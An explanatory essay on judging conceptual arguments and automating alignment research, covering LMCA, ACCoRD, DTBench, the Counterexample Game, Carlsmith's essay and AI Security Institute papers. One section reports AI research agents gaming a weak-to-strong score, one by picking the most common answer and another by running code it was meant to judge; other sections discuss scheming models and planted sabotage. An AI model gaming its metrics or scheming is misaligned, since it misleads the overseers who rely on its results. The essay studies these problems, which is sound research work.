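A funder can test an idea only if somebody knows how to test it. No experiment can show whether a machine that reports pain feels it, or which voting system is fairest. Testing other ideas would require instruments that nobody can build. Evaluators can still judge the reasoning behind such ideas, but they must do so without finding out whether the conclusions are true.

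### Trusting a theory without a test

String theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, is the best-known example in physics, because its distinctive effects would probably appear only at energies far beyond the reach of any particle accelerator. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid argued that physicists can have good reasons to trust such a theory anyway. They may have searched hard for alternatives and found none. The theory may explain things it wasn't designed to explain. Earlier theories from the same research tradition may have later passed their tests, as the theory of the Higgs particle did.

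In the argument from missing alternatives, a failed search for rival theories makes a theory more likely to be true because it suggests that few rivals exist. Say a physicist thinks there is a 40% chance that few rival theories could do the same job and a 60% chance that many could. The theory has a 50% chance of being true if it has few rivals and a 5% chance if it has many, so its overall chance of being true is 23%. Decades of searching would find no rivals 90% of the time if there are few, but only 30% of the time if there are many. If the search finds none, the chance that there are few rivals rises from 40% to 67%, and the theory's chance of being true rises from 23% to 35%.

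The 30% is open to objection, because rivals may be hard to find, or everyone looking for them may have had the same training. If a search would miss them 80% of the time even when there are many, failing to find any raises the theory's chance only from 23% to 24%. Some physicists work on other approaches to quantum gravity, and so deny that the search has failed. George Ellis and Joe Silk objected more broadly in *Nature* in 2014 that science would lose credibility if arguments like these replaced experimental tests.

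Dawid's reasons carry less weight for a theory that a language model has just written. One model may fail a thousand times to find a rival theory because of the same blind spot, and nobody has a long record of how such theories fare when tested.

### Rating the argument instead of the conclusion

People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on how good an argument is. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) try to measure reasoning this way in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They call a question *conceptual* if nobody has access to the right answer or to an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Most of philosophy and many questions about the future of AI fit this description.

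Suppose Alice proposes that the right action is always the one with the best total consequences for everyone. Bob objects that her theory fails if the universe contains infinitely many people. A supporter and an opponent of the theory can agree that Alice needs to answer this objection, and that it would be nearly irrelevant if she had limited her theory to a finite world.

The researchers collected texts that defend a position and arguments against them, called critiques. A rater scores each critique from 0 to 1 for its *centrality* (how much the point it attacks matters to the text) and its *strength* (how well the attack succeeds). The rater also scores its correctness, its clarity, how much of it is irrelevant, and whether it keeps to a single issue, then gives an overall rating. Rating a short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes.

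One argument is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone, which many philosophers think is impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Three raters gave overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 to a critique that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports a belief, and a reader can accept the report without thinking that Bertie ought to do anything. The same raters gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to a critique that the moral claim is in the second premise, since "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs" includes her moral ones.

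Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, so a judge who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have rated them equally. The language model Claude Opus 4 made a similar mistake and gave the bad critique a score of 0.9.

Raters agree less on the separate scores than on the overall one. Four of them rated a critique of approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. Supporters of the system say voters needn't think strategically. According to the critique, a voter who likes candidates A and B and hates C should still vote only for A if C is sure to lose.

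| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Finnveden thought the critique made a nearly perfect case on a minor point, while Cooper thought it made a fair case on a more important one. They still gave it the same overall rating. Cooper and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a model on centrality multiplied by strength, rather than on either alone.

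### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Anthropic combined this dataset with two other tests. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, describe the three parts:

- *LMCA* (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is the set of rated critiques, which has grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 texts. A model rates the arguments, and its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. LMCA makes up 60% of the index.
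- *ACCoRD* (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences fit together. Models generated close to 14,000 items, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved. It makes up 20%.
- *DTBench* (Decision Theory Benchmark) has 407 multiple-choice questions about situations in which somebody can predict the decision-maker's choice, or in which the decision-maker deals with near copies of itself. It makes up the remaining 20%.

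DTBench questions have correct answers even though decision theory is full of disputes. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. Philosophers who agree on these averages still disagree about whether they are a reason to take one box, since the money is already in place when you choose. Epoch AI notes that another 130 questions cover models' attitudes to such disputes, and the index leaves those out.

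A score of 0 on the index means guessing, and 100 means the highest possible result on all three tests. Because human ratings are noisy, the researchers estimate that even perfect judgement would score only about 85 on LMCA, which would limit the index to about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). The best model on August 10, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 ± 2.1.

Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench questions correctly, so most of the remaining room for improvement is in LMCA and ACCoRD. Under the current weights, a model with perfect scores on ACCoRD and DTBench would get 40 points even if its ratings of arguments were worthless. The LMCA score alone is therefore a better guide than the combined score for choosing an AI judge of arguments.

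### One researcher's judgement

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. Other people also rated some of them, bringing the total to 2,140 ratings, but about 50 arguments received four to six ratings each. At least 60% of the arguments must therefore have been rated by only one person, nearly always Cooper.

This matters less if other experts would have given similar ratings. To find out, four to six people independently rated the group of about 50 arguments, then discussed them for seven or eight hours in total. Cooper and colleagues report that the raters agreed with each other well compared with how well models agree with people. If each expert's ratings correlated with perfect judgement at 0.85 and their errors were independent, two experts' ratings would correlate at about 0.72 (0.85²), and they would prefer the same one of two random arguments about 76% of the time. The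 researchers in TASTE agreed on 53% of proposals before discussion. Part of the difference is probably because LMCA includes many plainly bad arguments.

The raters work together and discuss their disagreements, so assuming that their errors are independent is generous. If they all undervalued some kind of argument, they would still agree with one another, and a model that valued it correctly would lose points. A model that scored well above 85 might have learned Cooper's habits instead of judging better than she does. She also reviewed her biggest disagreements with the strongest AI judges, which can catch slips but may also pull her ratings towards those of the models she is testing.

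Other researchers have begun to use these ratings as a standard. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scores models by how closely their ratings match those of a single reference rater on 747 of the critiques.

A judge could also do well on LMCA by recognising who wrote a critique. In an earlier version of the dataset, language models had written 478 of the 951 critiques, and those were disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. Suppose half the critiques come from models and average 0.2, the other half come from people and average 0.5, and ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 0.25. A judge that could only tell models from people would then correlate with the ratings at about 0.51, for a score of 51. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that raters could often tell when a model had written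 a critique, although the rating form didn't show its source.

### Consistent and wrong

ACCoRD needs no human ratings because it uses logic as the standard. Suppose one copy of a model estimates a 20% chance that AI systems will one day have feelings. Another copy, prompted separately, estimates a 35% chance that they will have both feelings and legal rights. The two estimates can't both be right, because every future in which AI systems have feelings and legal rights is also one in which they have feelings.

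Someone who bet at these odds would lose money whatever happened. They would sell for $20 a ticket that pays $100 if AI systems have feelings, and buy for $35 a ticket that pays $100 if AI systems have both feelings and rights, leaving them $15 down. They would stay $15 down if AI systems have both, because the two payments cancel out, or if AI systems never have feelings, because neither ticket pays. If AI systems have feelings but no rights, the bettor would lose $115.

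Inconsistency like this is a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning on a subject, and Cooper and colleagues interpret it that way. But consistency is much weaker evidence that the reasoning can be trusted. The model could satisfy the rule by changing 35% to 15%, even if both events were almost certain. It could also answer 50% to every question of this kind without thinking about any of them. Some of ACCoRD's 18 types of rule would probably detect that, but none can detect beliefs that are false but fully consistent with each other.

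An inconsistent judge can be more accurate than a consistent one. Suppose one model gives a 60% chance that AI systems will get feelings and a 62% chance that they will get both feelings and rights. This slightly breaks the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. Another model gives 10% and 5%, which follows the rule. If AI systems do get both, the average Brier score is 0.15 for the inconsistent model and 0.86 for the consistent one, where lower is better.

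### The Counterexample Game

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a counterexample, revising the definition to deal with it, and then looking for another. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do this for 20 concepts, such as friend, weed, lying and forgiving. One copy of a model proposed the counterexamples and another revised the definition.

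One definition of a game was "an activity done for fun". A model gave the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying it, and everyone who judged it accepted it. Another counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as the judge, accepted it, partly because psychologists call make-believe a game. Four of the five human judges rejected it because they didn't think make-believe without rules was a game.

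These five people, three philosophy graduate students and the two researchers, each judged 60 counterexamples written by Opus 4.5. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. Pairing each person's verdicts with those of Opus gives 300 pairs, which divide as follows.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Opus accepts | 84 | 96 |
| Opus rejects | 12 | 108 |

A person agreed with Opus 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one. Someone using Opus as a first filter could therefore discard what it rejects with little loss, but would have to check what it accepts.

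Opus was lenient, but it agreed with people more often than chance would predict. Two people agreed 68% of the time on average, and because people rejected most counterexamples, they would have agreed about 56% of the time by chance. Their agreement was therefore about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect, while agreement between Opus and a person was about a third of the way. Opus may sort good counterexamples from bad ones about as well as another philosopher would, but with a lower standard for accepting them. This leniency does most harm when researchers use Opus's verdicts to report what share of a model's arguments are good.

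No answer key shows whether the people or the model had the better standard. Opus was also judging its own counterexamples, which may have made it more generous.

Accepting a bad objection can make a theory worse, because it leads to changing a definition that didn't need changing. In a longer version of the game, three other models took turns for 50 rounds. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but their accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after two rounds. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted fell from 48% to 9%, so most of the later repairs responded to objections that even this lenient judge would have rejected. Having models criticise and revise a research proposal 50 times might likewise add many qualifications without improving the idea.

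### Three kinds of safety research

A mistaken argument about whether an AI system is safe may do damage before anyone finds the mistake, whereas a bad definition of a game does little damage. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith asks how far AI systems could take over *alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. He classifies research by how people can evaluate it.

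| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | An example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | By whether a clear measure improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | By experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out what else changes when a model learns to write insecure code |
| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing | Working out what could go wrong with a system nobody has built |

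The division depends on what evidence a judge has, not on how original the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because others could check its mathematics and predictions.

He thinks people have been good at evaluating normal science but worse at evaluating conceptual research, where disagreements last much longer. He therefore proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using a lot of that automated labour to find better ways of judging conceptual alignment research. He compares this to building an AI system that can do physics, which may not require its builders to do much physics themselves.

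Some of the experiments he suggests use questions whose answers are known but hidden from the judge:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether help from an AI system lets those readers find them.
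- Train a model only on text from before a certain date, and check its forecasts against what happened.

A method that worked on all of these would deserve some trust on questions without known answers. Carlsmith also points out that a judge can consider where a piece of work came from as well as the work itself. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a high score for consistency becomes weaker evidence as models get better at constructing consistent stories.

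### A problem with a score

Anthropic tried automation at the measurable end in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem resembles the one people will face if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

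PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods for predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 on the same task in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, while the two researchers could hardly have worked more than 170, even at 12 hours a day. The agents also started with the researchers' code and could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times.

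Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the human researchers chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has one objective measure of success. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether agents can choose a problem worth solving.

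Even with such a clear score, some agents found ways to raise it without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On a coding task, another was supposed to predict whether the code worked but ran it instead. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. People could recognise the tricks because they knew what the score was meant to measure.

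The agents' methods also worked less well in other settings. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then tried only one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, which could be noise, and they suspect that they applied it badly. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale.

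Anthropic suggests that trying a huge number of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible when a server can score each attempt, and the agents' score of 0.97 is evidence for it. It doesn't help with conceptual research, where somebody has to judge the argument for each additional idea.

### Mistakes that pass review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute challenge the plan to hand research over to AI gradually, starting with empirical work. They argue that this plan could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI researcher isn't *scheming*, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

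Their reason is that even empirical research depends on judgements that people make badly. An experiment can measure how often a model lies in a test, but somebody has to decide what to infer from this about a more capable model in the real world. If people make systematic mistakes in such decisions, a model trained on their approval will learn the same mistakes.

Training can also make errors harder to see. Imagine 100 AI-written papers, 20 with an obvious error and 10 with a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they reject 19 papers and let 11 bad ones through. The developer then trains the model on these reviews until it stops making obvious errors. In the next 100 papers, rejections fall from 19 to one, which looks like a large improvement, but the number of bad papers that get through falls only from 11 to nine.

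Together, good papers can also lead to a bad conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% before the research, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5%, roughly 50 times higher. Papers written by copies of one model are especially likely to depend on the same assumptions, for the same reason that copies are poor judges of one another.

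A safety decision requires somebody to combine many arguments and know which of them would fail together. LMCA doesn't test this skill, because it only covers judging how good each argument is.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues most about whether good judgement carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't. Carlsmith would train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still check, and use the result to predict how it will do on the hardest. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can confirm this prediction without a way to evaluate answers to the hardest problems, which is what was missing in the first place.

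The evidence is limited and mixed. Cooper and colleagues compared ten models from 2025 and earlier with and without extended reasoning. With it, six rated arguments slightly better, three slightly worse, and one the same. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. Models with greater general ability did tend to rate arguments better, though, and scores have kept rising since. But these scores measure agreement with Cooper's ratings, so higher scores don't necessarily mean better judgement on questions she would get wrong.

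### Tests that are too dangerous to run

Scientists in every field make mistakes and usually correct them later, as physicists did when they gave up the ether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on such corrections, because the event that reveals the mistake may be the release of a dangerous system. Carlsmith accepts that the stakes differ. A company can restart a training run spoiled by a mistake, but it may have no second chance after a mistaken safety assessment.

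*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the same institute's alignment team, describes this as a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. A developer who wants a model to make money can test it with a pretend trading account, then a real one, and finally a whole company. Each test is riskier than the one before, but even a failed company provides some feedback. A developer who wants to know whether a superintelligent system is safe can't risk releasing it to find out. The safe tests, such as asking experts whether the research looks good, are far less direct.

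The note acknowledges that it contains little that is new, and three of the people it thanks appear to be among the longer paper's authors, so the two aren't independent opinions. It also says the argument depends on how much each new model differs from the last. If the difference is slight, tests on today's models provide a good deal of evidence about tomorrow's. One reader replied that progress has so far been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between models because companies release them more often.

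Taking smaller steps between models helps only if it reduces the risk of each step enough to make up for the larger number of steps, or gives people time to notice a mistake before the next model builds on it. If each of ten new models has a 2% chance of an undetected mistake, the chance of at least one is 18%. With twenty steps of half the size and a 1% chance each, it is still 18%, so halving the steps would have to cut the risk of each by more than half to lower the total.

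The reader who pointed to continuous progress added that people also find it hard to do alignment research without a measurable goal. This is a fair objection to leaving the work to people. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains errors, but expect AI errors to be harder to find, partly because they may not resemble the mistakes reviewers are used to.

Both sides want to test evaluation methods on problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that only experts can answer, or research finished after a model's training data ends. They also propose having an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers while a team, with AI help, tries to find them. If the team found 95 of 100 hidden errors, that would show its review works against that kind of sabotage. It might still miss a model's unintended errors, which nobody can plant for a test.
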